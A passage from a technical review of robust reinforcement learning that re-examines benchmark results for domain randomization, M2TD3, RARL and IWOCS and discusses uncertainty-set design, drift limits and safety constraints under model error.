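In worst-case scores, the two methods differ clearly only on Ant, where the difference is nearly ten times its standard error. The difference is a little under two standard errors on Walker and less than one on the other three tasks. In average scores, domain randomization is clearly ahead on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the two methods are about equal on the other two tasks.

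M2TD3's lead over domain randomization, 1.0 to 0.52, is weaker evidence than it appears. Ant and HumanoidStandup contribute almost equally to the lead, but the HumanoidStandup difference could easily be chance. M2TD3 beat plain TD3 there by only 7,324 points, less than a third of M2TD3's standard deviation, and the scaling counts that gap as a full unit. The same scaling produces NR-MDP's score of −2.22 on HumanoidStandup. Without that task, the worst-case average would rise from −0.58 to −0.18 for NR-MDP and from 0.52 to 0.64 for domain randomization.

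A scaled score of 1 also doesn't show whether the robot works. On Hopper, it is a return of 274 in the worst model. Plain TD3 earns about 3,010 on the nominal hopper in the tests by Tanabe and colleagues, so M2TD3's hopper most likely falls over early in its worst model, as do the other four. An engineer who needs the robot to stay upright everywhere in the range would have to reject all five policies.

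### The original M2TD3 tests

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters, training ten policies per method on each task. They evaluated the policies using ten values per parameter and 30 runs in each model. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomization on 13 tasks, and domain randomization had a higher average score on 13, though not the same 13. M2TD3 scored higher on both measures on six tasks, including two of the three Walker tasks, so a better worst case doesn't always mean a lower average return.

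M2TD3 had its clearest success on a pendulum on a cart, where the pole mass ranged from 1 to 31 and the maximum return was about 1,000. Plain TD3 averaged 734 over the range but earned only 24 in its worst model. Domain randomization raised the average to 932 and the worst case to 318, while M2TD3 averaged 966 with a worst case of 822. The policy trained with domain randomization handled most pole masses well but failed with light poles, which is the kind of failure worst-case training is meant to prevent. Light poles are a small part of the range, so they have little effect on the average.

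RARL did very badly in these tests, with a negative worst-case return on every Ant and HalfCheetah task. But Tanabe and colleagues tested a modified version, in which the adversary chose physical parameters instead of forces. They also built it on DDPG, so the fair comparison is with the DDPG version of their own method, which beat RARL's worst case on all 19 tasks. Both methods have the same objective, so this result supports their argument that training the agent and adversary in turns works poorly.

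Two tasks show how much a ranking can depend on the range the experimenters choose. With Hopper's friction between 0.1 and 3.0, M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 621 and domain randomization 528. With an upper limit of 2.0, the order reversed, and the returns were far higher:

| Hopper's friction range | Plain TD3, worst case | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomization, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
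| 0.1 to 3.0 | 400 | 621 | 528 |
| 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,840 | 2,880 | 3,420 |

Which method looks better on the hopper depends on whether the test includes high friction, where something evidently goes wrong. Tanabe and colleagues think that M2TD3's training doesn't fully solve its harder optimization problem. If returns barely change over a narrow range, maximizing the average also gives a good worst case, and domain randomization wins because its problem is easier to solve. The narrow range would also distort the scaled scores used in RRLS, which divide a method's lead over plain TD3 by M2TD3's lead. M2TD3 beat plain TD3 by only 40 points over that range, so domain randomization's lead of 580 would become a worst-case score of 14.5.

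RRLS is a partial check on these results, because its five tasks have the same ranges and training length as five of the 19. Zouitine and colleagues ran the published M2TD3 code themselves. On each of the five tasks, their tests and the original ones agreed on whether M2TD3 or domain randomization had the higher worst-case return, which is some reassurance given how noisy each result is. The returns matched well on Walker and Hopper but not on Ant. M2TD3's worst-case return on Ant was about 100 in the original tests and 2,323 in RRLS, and domain randomization's average return was 3,620 in the original tests and 7,501 in RRLS. The two teams may have used different versions of the simulated robot. Returns from different papers aren't safe to compare, even when the task has the same name.

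### IWOCS and its unusual scores

IWOCS, the method that keeps a growing list of worst cases, appears to beat the other methods by a wide margin. Zouitine and colleagues report a scaled worst-case score of 1.88 for it across 11 tasks, compared with 1.0 for M2TD3 and 0.70 for domain randomization. A variant that searches a fixed grid for the worst model scores 2.04. However, Zouitine and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from Tanabe and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods, and some of the numbers changed units when they were copied.

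The combined scores in the IWOCS paper aren't reliable because some of the scaled scores behind them mix units. On HumanoidStandup with two uncertain parameters, Tanabe and colleagues report a worst-case return of 73,000 for plain TD3, written as 0.73 in units of 100,000, and 65,000 for M2TD3, written as 6.50 in units of 10,000. The IWOCS paper's scaled scores fit these results only if 0.73 was subtracted from 6.50 as if the units were the same. This makes M2TD3's return look about nine times as high as plain TD3's, when it was actually lower. The same kind of error affects the worst-case scores on four other tasks and the average score on one. Four of RARL's average scores are also copies of its worst-case scores.

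The worst-case returns below are unscaled, which avoids the scaling problem. The number of uncertain parameters follows each task name. IWOCS builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), and plain SAC is that algorithm trained only on the nominal model.

| Task | Domain randomization (TD3) | M2TD3 | Plain SAC | IWOCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 1,640 | **4,130** | −1,000 | 900 |
| Ant, 3 | −320 | **100** | −2,100 | −520 |
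| HalfCheetah, 2 | 2,120 | **2,610** | −200 | 1,810 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | **1,090** | 930 | −260 | 250 |
| Hopper, 2 | 468 | 533 | 1,400 | **3,268** |
| Hopper, 3 | 210 | 284 | 580 | **1,266** |
| HumanoidStandup, 2 | **73,100** | 65,000 | 38,000 | 64,100 |
| HumanoidStandup, 3 | 54,100 | 62,000 | 36,000 | **68,600** |
| Pendulum, 2 | 57 | 356 | not given | **1,000** |
| Walker, 2 | 2,310 | 3,140 | 800 | **3,800** |
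| Walker, 3 | 1,320 | 1,940 | 500 | **3,890** |

IWOCS beats M2TD3 on 6 of the 11 tasks and loses on the other 5, so the two are much closer than they appear from the combined scores. IWOCS also scores below domain randomization on both Ant tasks and both HalfCheetah tasks. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the Ant results are due to very wide parameter ranges, since a robot with almost no mass moves chaotically and produces poor training data.

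The Hopper results warrant more caution. With two uncertain parameters, plain SAC, which has no protection against model uncertainty, has a worst-case return of 1,400, well over twice M2TD3's. The IWOCS runs started from a policy trained with domain randomization, and with the grid-search variant this policy already had a worst-case return of about 3,350. The search for worst cases did not improve on it in any of the ten runs. The high Hopper score therefore came from domain randomization, which scored about seven times as high in one team's hands as in another's. On HalfCheetah with two uncertain parameters, the search raised the worst-case return from 1,570 to about 3,020.

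A difference in the test grids may explain some of this. The worst parameters that the grid-search variant found are all consistent with a grid that stops short of each upper limit by a tenth of the range. On HumanoidStandup, for example, the heaviest torso among them is 14.41, but the range goes up to 16. Tanabe and colleagues seem to have included the upper limits. If the final IWOCS scores come from the shorter grid, its hopper was never tested at the highest friction, and the other hoppers collapsed at high friction.

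IWOCS also has a higher *average* return than domain randomization on 9 of the 11 tasks, which is surprising for a worst-case method. On Walker with three parameters, it averages 5,860, against 4,480. The different base algorithm could account for this, as could IWOCS's built-in system identification and fallback policy. The comparison doesn't include a version of domain randomization built on SAC and trained for the full number of steps, which would help separate these explanations. Running time can also differ for the same number of steps. IWOCS took 36 to 48 hours per run on the walking and standing robots, about twice as long as plain SAC.

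### What the tests favor

In all of these comparisons, the methods that sample the uncertainty set train on the same ranges they are tested on. Domain randomization draws parameters uniformly from those ranges, and the average score weights them uniformly, so the score measures almost exactly what the method maximizes. M2TD3 has the same advantage on the worst-case score. A real designer has to guess the ranges, and these scores don't show which method a bad guess would hurt more. Plain TD3 is at a disadvantage in the Hopper tasks with two or three parameters. Those tasks vary the torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0, but TD3 trains only at the nominal mass of 3.53, which the test never includes.

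M2TD3 also has an advantage over domain randomization that is unrelated to pessimism. Its critic receives the true parameters during training, while domain randomization's critic receives only states and actions. Domain randomization can use the parameters too, as it did in the puck-pushing experiment by Peng and colleagues. These benchmarks don't show how much of M2TD3's better worst case would remain if both critics had the true parameters. Batch sizes also differ in RRLS, where M2TD3 learns from 100 stored transitions at a time, while the settings for plain TD3 specify 256.

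The policies trained with domain randomization and M2TD3 also have no memory in either RRLS or the original M2TD3 tests. Engineers often use domain randomization with memory, which might improve both scores, so the benchmark results may understate how well it performs when used that way. Worst-case training could also use memory.

Most of the published comparisons come from people who were proposing one of the methods. Tanabe and colleagues tested their own method, M2TD3, on these tasks, and the IWOCS tests were also run by the team that developed it. These results aren't necessarily wrong, but a team naturally spends more effort getting its own method to work. RRLS is the most independent of the three. It comes from researchers who also develop robust methods, but none of the five methods they tested was their own. RRLS is therefore the best single piece of evidence here that M2TD3 protects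 against bad models better than domain randomization does, although the result is clear on only one of five tasks.

All the scores come from simulators in which the real system is, by construction, one of the models in the set, so they don't test how the methods perform when the models leave out a mechanism of the real system. The scores also date from 2022 and 2024, so the ranking is worth checking against newer comparisons. *RobustRLlib* (2026), for example, combines a library of robust reinforcement learning algorithms with a benchmark.

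## Under what conditions does each approach lose performance?

The benchmarks tested each policy on the same ranges it had trained on. In a real project, the designer's ranges may exclude the real system, or be so wide that the policy is trained for systems it will never control. Even when the ranges are right, domain randomization can produce a policy that performs well on average but terribly on a few models, and worst-case training can fail because its search for the worst case goes wrong.

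### Ranges that miss the real system

*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an example of training on too narrow a range. Its policies work alongside a safety filter that takes over when it predicts trouble. When a pendulum policy trained only at the nominal mass was tested at 0.7 times that mass, the filter stepped in about 30% of the time, although this varied a lot between runs. After training with masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times the nominal value, the filter never stepped in. On a cart-pole, the same change reduced interventions from 13.9% to 0.2%. A quadrotor policy was already robust, so randomization hardly helped it. Training on the wider range barely reduced performance at the nominal mass. However, the test mass was inside the randomized range, so the result doesn't show how well the pendulum policy would work at half the nominal mass.

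Training can also leave out a whole type of problem. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentRobustBench* on language models that call software tools, using 199 tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance to the text and tools the model works with. They compared two versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, one trained by reinforcement learning on 4,000 undisturbed examples and the other on about as many disturbed ones. Without disturbances, both solved about 64% of the tasks. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost under disturbance.

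| Disturbance | In the randomized training? | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and rephrased text | Yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| A second tool with the same name or a similar function | Yes | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed | Yes | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| A timeout or other error after the first call | No | 31.5 | 23.1 |

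Randomized training recovered 11.9 points under misleading tool information and 8.4 under runtime errors, which the training never included. Zhou and colleagues think the model became more persistent. After an error, it stopped without making another call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the other version. Most of the extra attempts succeeded, and total failures fell from 808 to 702.

However, ordinary training on undisturbed examples had evidently made the model worse at handling errors, so part of this improvement only undid that damage. Before either kind of reinforcement learning, the original model lost 23.7 points under runtime errors, almost the same as the randomized version.

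Another test measured how much accuracy suffers when training omits misleading tool information. Training only on typos and confusable tools raised accuracy under misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Adding misleading information to the training set, while keeping its total size the same, raised accuracy to 30.3%. Training without it therefore gave a little over a third of the gain.

Including an effect in randomized training doesn't guarantee improvement either. The training covered confusable tools but made no difference to accuracy on tasks with them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the small model lacks the capacity to tell such tools apart. At least one 32-billion-parameter model in their tests lost no accuracy on these tasks, so the tasks are solvable.

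### Ranges that are too wide

Every randomization range can be widened until it is sure to include the real system. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this widening helps on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. The tests used three algorithms. PPO learns from data that the current policy has just collected, SAC also reuses old data, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it.

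They trained each algorithm without randomization and with four widths of randomization. All values are multiples of the nominal ones:

| Width | Mass | Damping | Motor strength | Friction | Length | Draws close to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 | 100% |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 | 15% |
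| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 2.7% |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.16% |

The last column gives the share of training simulators in which all five parameters fall inside the narrow range. This share can be calculated from the ranges if the parameters vary independently.

The policies then ran in two sets of 15 simulators, with 10 episodes in each and no further training. The first set used parameters from the narrow ranges. The second, shifted set used parameters outside the narrow ranges but inside the broad ones. For example, a mass was between 0.70 and 0.85 or between 1.15 and 1.30.

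Near the nominal model, narrow randomization often beat training without randomization, and widening the ranges could reduce the gain. On the shifted simulators, the broad and extensive ranges covered every test but didn't consistently beat the narrow and moderate ones. On the finger-spinning task, narrow randomization did well with all three algorithms even though the shifted tests were outside its ranges. No algorithm had a consistent advantage under randomization. SAC gained a lot on two walking-robot tasks, but broader ranges hurt several combinations of algorithm and task. Hamed and colleagues show the returns only as box plots, so the size of these effects is hard to quantify.

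They explain the losses by a trade-off between covering more systems and learning each one well. As the last column of the table shows, only about one training episode in 600 takes place close to the nominal model under the extensive ranges. The shifted region also gets few episodes, about 3% under the broad ranges and 0.2% under the extensive ones. So the policy has to rely almost entirely on what it learned from other systems.

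The extensive ranges also have a different center from the narrow ones. Their average damping is 1.65 times the nominal value, compared with 1.1 for the narrow ranges, so some of the lost return may come from training around the wrong center. Hamed and colleagues also tested only the best training run for each setting. If wide ranges make training fail more often, this selection hides the failures, and an engineer who can do only one run would see a larger loss of return.

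*Learning When to Act* suggests adding the mass to the policy's inputs so that the policy doesn't have to compromise across all systems. Wide randomization ranges should also reduce performance less for policies with memory, though Hamed and colleagues didn't test this.

### Rare systems that the average neglects

Even when its parameter ranges are correct, domain randomization can sacrifice performance on a small group of systems because it maximizes average return. If one simulator in a hundred is difficult, gaining one point on each of the other 99 offsets a loss of up to 99 points on the difficult one. In the RRLS benchmark, a policy trained with domain randomization averaged 7,501 on the four-legged robot but scored about 20 in the worst model.

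Training can give difficult systems even less weight than the objective does. Suppose one episode in ten uses a difficult simulator, where the robot falls after 50 steps, and the others last 1,000 steps. The difficult simulator supplies only about 0.6% of the recorded steps. An algorithm that samples stored steps at random will rarely train on those steps, so it has little chance to learn how to keep the robot from falling.

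A test can miss the same systems. If 1% of the parameter space is dangerous, 15 randomly drawn simulators will all fall outside that 1% 86% of the time. Tests like those by Hamed and colleagues therefore can't rule out this failure.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, shift the weights toward simulators in which the current policy does badly. If simulator k has an initial weight ρ_k and an estimated return J_k, its new weight is

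$$w_k\;\propto\;\rho_k\,e^{-J_k/\tau}$$

The program chooses τ so that the relative entropy between the new and old weights stays within a budget. For the delivery robot, a budget of 0.51 lets the weight on icy floors rise from 10% to 50%. Medium then scores 60, Slow 45 and Fast 25, the same as CVaR at α = 0.2. The new weights change gradually with the returns, unlike those in CVaR. The designer still has to choose between average and bad cases, now by setting the budget.

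### Sets that contain impossible systems

Worst-case methods can be too cautious because their uncertainty set contains systems that can't exist. Rectangular sets often contain such systems because they can't express correlations across states and actions. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this limitation.

Suppose a robot has to accelerate down a corridor and brake at the end. If the whole floor is grippy, it drives fast and stops in time. If the whole floor is icy, its wheels spin, so it arrives slowly and has little need to brake. It crashes only if the floor is grippy where it accelerates and icy where it brakes.

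| Policy | Grippy throughout | Icy throughout | Grippy, then icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 60 | −200 |
| Creep | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the floor is the same throughout, accelerating guarantees 60 points and creeping guarantees 40. A rectangular set adds the last column, where accelerating leads to a crash, so the planner creeps. On a uniform floor that crash can't happen, and creeping loses 20 points on ice and 60 on a grippy floor. Some buildings do have wet patches, and there the caution would be sensible, so the designer has to know which kind of floor to expect.

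Rectangular sets can be too large even when the errors are unrelated. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* that, with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets for transition probabilities are ellipsoids, which aren't rectangular. An ellipsoid limits the combined size of all the errors, so they can't all reach their worst values at once.

Suppose 100 independent estimates each contribute a standard error of 1 point to the estimated return. A rectangular set that allows every estimate to be two standard errors too high at once lowers the guaranteed return by 200 points. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of their sum is only 10 points, and allowing for two standard errors in the sum would lower the guarantee by 20 points, a tenth as much.

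### Limiting how fast the system can change

Zouitine and colleagues kept the opponent but limited its speed. In their time-constrained robust MDP, the simulator parameters ξ can move by at most L per step:

$$\|\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t\|\le L$$

At any moment, the same parameters also apply in every state, so the floor can't be icy in one place and grippy in another. At L = 0, the system is fixed. If L is as large as the whole set, the opponent can choose any parameters at every step.

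The speed limit makes the worst next parameters depend on the current ones. The value function therefore needs ξ as an input:

$$V(s,\xi)\leftarrow\max_a\min_{\|b\|\le L}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\xi+b}(s,a)}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s',\xi+b)\big]$$

Here b is the opponent's change to the parameters. Zouitine and colleagues proved that repeating this update converges to a single answer, without assuming rectangularity. This holds only if the policy can observe ξ, which is rarely possible on a real machine. They therefore tested three versions:

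- The oracle version gives the policy the true parameters.
- The stacked version gives it the previous state and action, from which it may be able to infer something about the parameters.
- The plain version gives it only the current state.

They also bounded how much drift can change the worst-case return when the policy can't see the parameters, but the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100. If the next-state probabilities change by a total of only 0.001 per step, the bound allows a change of 9.9 in the return after one step and more than 100 after 11.

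The experiments added the speed limit to RARL and M2TD3 on the five RRLS robots, with ten seeds each. Each parameter ranged from 0 to 1, and the speed limit L was 0.001 per step, so a parameter needed a full 1,000-step episode to cross its range. In the drifting test, a new adversary trained for 5 million steps against each finished policy to find the most harmful drift. The two static tests kept the parameters fixed and covered the same 1,000 models as RRLS. Scores again use a scale on which plain TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

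| Method | Drifting | Static, worst case | Static, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Plain TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| RARL with speed limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| RARL with speed limit, stacked | 1.78 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
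| M2TD3 with speed limit, oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| RARL with speed limit, oracle | 2.54 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| M2TD3, oracle | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| RARL, oracle | −0.86 | −0.25 | −1.04 |

The static scores for domain randomization, M2TD3 and RARL are identical to those in RRLS, so they evidently come from the same runs and don't confirm the benchmark independently.

The speed limit raised M2TD3's drifting score from 1.00 to 2.90, about twice domain randomization's 1.47. It also raised the score of plain RARL, but only to 1.46. That is slightly below domain randomization, although Zouitine and colleagues write that the speed-limited policies beat all the others in this test.

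The drifting test is also much closer to an average than to a worst case, and all twelve methods rank in the same order on it as on the static average. On the four-legged robot, domain randomization scored 7,247 under hostile drift, compared with a static average of 7,501 and a static worst case of about 20. The adversary probably moved too slowly to reach the very bad parameters until much of the episode had passed. This explains why domain randomization beats M2TD3 in this test, and it means that high drifting scores are not evidence that a method can handle a permanently bad system.

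The static worst case is the relevant test of that protection. With the speed limit, M2TD3's worst-case return rose from 2,032 to 3,287 on HalfCheetah but fell from 2,323 to −271 on Ant. The other three robots showed smaller gains that are within the noise. The overall scores of 1.02 and 1.00 are nearly equal because the loss on Ant offsets these gains.

The oracle scores show why opponents without a speed limit produce cautious policies. Even when its policy knew the current parameters, M2TD3 scored 1.39 in the drifting test, compared with 3.07 when training also limited how fast the parameters could change. Knowing the robot's current mass is of little use if it can be completely different at the next step, but the policy can adapt to it when the drift is slow.

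One step of memory helped RARL in the drifting test, but M2TD3's score fell from 2.90 to 2.10. The fall comes entirely from HumanoidStandup. Without that task, M2TD3 scores 2.62 in the plain version, 2.98 in the stacked version and 3.41 with the true parameters, which is the expected order. HumanoidStandup is also a poor basis for a ranking here because M2TD3's unscaled drifting returns on that task are below plain TD3's, which is inconsistent with its scaled score of 1.

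Some of M2TD3's gain over domain randomization may come from its better-informed critic and be unrelated to drift. Speed-limited RARL, which lacks that advantage and is the fairer comparison, does no better than domain randomization. The new version of M2TD3 also replaced the five candidate worst cases with a neural network that reacts to the current state, so the speed limit wasn't the only change.

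The advantage extended to other kinds of drift. Zouitine and colleagues also moved the parameters along fixed schedules, such as a straight line toward a corner of the set. Across four schedules and five robots, plain speed-limited M2TD3 beat domain randomization in 17 of 20 comparisons, while ordinary M2TD3 lost to it in 16.

A later method, *TCRL* (2026), applies a similar limit to errors in what the policy observes, in constrained MDPs. If p_t is the error at step t, its change from the previous step can't exceed a limit that grows over time:

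$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|$$

Here α is a positive constant. Since the limit never shrinks, a persistent error allows ever larger jumps. This opponent starts slowly but may speed up, so it suits a sensor that deteriorates at an increasing rate better than one that drifts steadily.

### Sets so wide that only timid policies survive

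A set can also be too wide without containing anything physically impossible. Take the earlier action that earns 1 and leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10, and otherwise to one worth 0. If the set contains every distribution within a given relative entropy of these probabilities, the action's worst-case value falls quickly as the limit rises:

| Limit on relative entropy | Lowest probability of the good state | Worst-case value |
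|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 1.0 |

At 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, the opponent can make a one-in-ten chance of failure a certainty. For a one-in-a-thousand chance, the threshold would be 6.9. Beyond the threshold, the planner treats any action with that much risk as certain to fail, so only actions without the risk look acceptable.

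Even a small limit on relative entropy per step can allow a large total over an episode, because the limit applies to each step separately. With a limit of 0.01, the total can reach 10 over 1,000 steps. That would be enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, although the limit at each step restricts how the opponent can use the total.

Some designers introduce this much pessimism by accident. Kim and Sreenath point out that taking the lowest value among m sampled next states corresponds to a relative entropy of log m. With 10 samples, this is 2.3, the value in the last row of the table. A designer who increases the number of samples to improve accuracy therefore also makes the policy more cautious.

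In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) report that on a simulated hopper, policies trained with a small limit performed poorly under disturbances, while those trained with a large limit were so cautious that they earned lower returns than they could have. Large limits can also destabilize training, because an untrained policy already has low returns and the opponent lowers its value estimates further, leaving the program little to learn from.

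They therefore start with a small limit ε and raise it as the policy improves. The update is

$$\varepsilon\leftarrow\varepsilon-\lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]+2c\,(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{target}})\Big)$$

The multiplier β measures how much value the policy would lose if the limit rose slightly, λ is the step size, and c sets the pull toward the target. When more robustness would greatly reduce value, the limit rises slowly or falls. Satheesh and colleagues report an average return 24.1% higher under disturbances than with the alternatives they tested, which included fixed limits and simpler schedules.

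Part of that gain may come from ending with a smaller set. The update stops changing ε when

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{target}}-\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]}{2c(1-\gamma)}$$

which is below the target whenever β is positive. A policy trained this way may never have faced the full set that the designer specified. That could be a good compromise if the target was too ambitious, but the designer can then claim robustness only up to the limit that training reached.

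### Adversarial training that goes wrong

A policy that is merely too cautious should have a low average return but a good worst-case return. If both are low, training has probably failed. On HalfCheetah, RARL had an average return of 207 and a return of −212 in its worst model. Domain randomization had an average of 6,170 and a worst case of 2,211, so RARL's much lower average did not come with a better worst case.

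The speed limit weakened the opponent and raised RARL's average there to 6,093 and its worst case across fixed systems to 1,739. One likely reason is that the original opponent was so strong that the policy had little chance to learn to run.

Giving RARL's policy the true parameters (the oracle version) lowered its static worst-case return on HumanoidStandup from about 67,800 to 45,600. Extra information can't lower the best achievable return, because a policy can ignore it. The oracle version must therefore have learned a policy well short of the best one, although the returns varied a lot between seeds.

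Kim and Sreenath use a network that predicts one number for each state and action, equivalent to the multiplier β in the relative-entropy formula, instead of training an opponent to generate disturbances. The program uses this number to give more weight to next states with low values. The formula gives its highest value at the correct number, so if the averages are accurate, a wrong prediction can only make the estimate more cautious. The formula is also nearly flat near that maximum, so a small error has little effect, and halving the error cuts the effect to about a quarter.

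Kim and Sreenath report that the full method, including the reweighted simulators, outperforms other robust methods and performs better under dynamics outside its training conditions. They describe the usual adversarial methods as prone to oscillation. But replacing the adversary still leaves the problem of choosing the uncertainty set, and the policy can still be too cautious if the limit is too large.

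### Outside the distribution or the set

Neither approach guarantees performance on a system that the designer left out. Domain randomization gives such a system zero weight in the average, and worst-case training excludes it from the minimum. Methods that limit how fast parameters can drift also lack this guarantee, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that their policies may perform worse when a disturbance goes beyond the chosen parameters.

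A policy may still handle such a system, as the narrow finger-spinning policies did on the shifted simulators and the language model did with runtime errors. But in both cases, tests after training showed this, and the objective gave no reason to rely on it. A designer can test whether a policy handles values outside its training range, for example by training with masses up to 1.15 times the nominal value and testing at 1.3. This test works only for effects that the simulator can produce.

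## Which approach keeps a safety limit on the real system?

A designer can use a constrained MDP, which sets a limit on expected cost, to keep the machine from hitting people or damaging itself. With many plausible simulators, the designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average across simulators or to each one. Neither choice guarantees that the real system stays within the limit.

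### Limiting the average cost

Domain randomization already estimates averages, so the obvious extension is to limit the average cost as well:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big]\le d$$

Suppose the delivery robot's Fast policy never falls on normal floors but falls in half its runs on icy ones. If one floor in ten is icy, it averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 falls per run, which is within a budget of 0.1. But in a building where every floor is icy, it averages 0.5 falls per run, five times the budget.

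The average limits how many buildings can be this bad. The number of falls can't be negative, so if the average across buildings is at most 0.1 falls per run, at most one building in five can have 0.5 or more.

Keeping the limit in every simulator isn't enough either, as As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, show with a small counterexample. A system starts in a state with two actions, and either action leads to one of two final states. In the first final state, the system earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, forever. In the second, it gets neither. The real probabilities of reaching the first state are slightly higher than the simulated ones. With a difference of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the numbers are:

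| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance of the costly state, real | Expected cost, simulated | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.51 | 0.52 | 4.59 | 4.68 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.50 | 4.59 |

With a budget of 4.59, domain randomization picks the risky action because it has the higher return and just meets the budget in simulation. The policy then exceeds the budget on the real system, however small the difference between the simulators and reality. All the simulators in the example have the same probabilities, so neither changing their distribution nor training for the worst of them would help.

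The violation here is only 2%, though, and it shrinks as the simulators get closer to reality. A slightly lower budget in training would have prevented it, but the practical problem is knowing how large that safety margin has to be.

### Worst-case limits

A robust constrained MDP requires the policy to stay within the budget even in the worst model of the uncertainty set:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\xi\in U}J(\pi,\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\xi\in U}C(\pi,\xi)\le d$$

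This rules out Fast whenever the set contains an icy floor. But the formula contains two separate searches, which may find different worst-case models. For the delivery robot, a sticky floor was worst for the return and a slightly slippery one was worst for collisions.

That makes the problem much harder to solve. In an ordinary constrained MDP, an algorithm can train on the reward minus a weight times the cost. It raises the weight while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it otherwise. For any fixed weight, this is a plain MDP with one reward.

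Suppose a policy has a return of 20 and no collisions on a sticky floor, and a return of 90 with 0.4 collisions per run on a slippery one. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the combined scores are 20 and 50. An adversary that minimizes the combined score picks the sticky floor, where there are no collisions to reduce. The penalty would have to exceed 175 before the slippery floor scored worse. Evaluating return under one model and collisions under another avoids this, but then no single model with a single reward represents the problem.

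According to As and colleagues, two papers from 2024 made notable theoretical progress. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as a game and give a penalty-based algorithm that provably converges to a safe policy. "Strong duality" means that the right penalty leads to the best return possible within the limit. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal return as well as safety.

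The epigraph form searches over target returns instead of weighting cost against return. The algorithm picks a target return b and looks for a policy whose worst-case return is at least b and whose worst-case cost is at most d. If it finds one, it raises b, and otherwise it lowers b. Finding the best return between 0 and 100 to within one point takes seven rounds, each with its own robust optimization. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) object that this search takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to errors in the estimated values.

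They also object to limiting the total cost. A run with a cost of 0.1 at each of 50 steps has a total of 5, while a run with one severe impact of cost 4 has a total of only 4. If the impact is what breaks the robot, the limit should apply to the highest cost during the run. They calculate this peak cost backward from later states:

$$Q_{\text{peak}}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s),\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_{\text{peak}}(s')]\big\}$$

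When γ is close to 1 and the system is deterministic, the value at the start is roughly the highest cost still to come. In a random system, the value is again an average over outcomes. If a crash has a cost of 1 and happens with probability one half at the next step, the peak value is only about 0.5, so a limit of 0.5 would allow this crash risk.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail for peak costs, even with just two states. Adjusting the price may then never lead to the best safe policy. Instead, they minimize the larger of two quantities:

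$$\min_\pi\;\max\Big\{\frac{F(\pi)}{\beta},\;G(\pi)\Big\}$$

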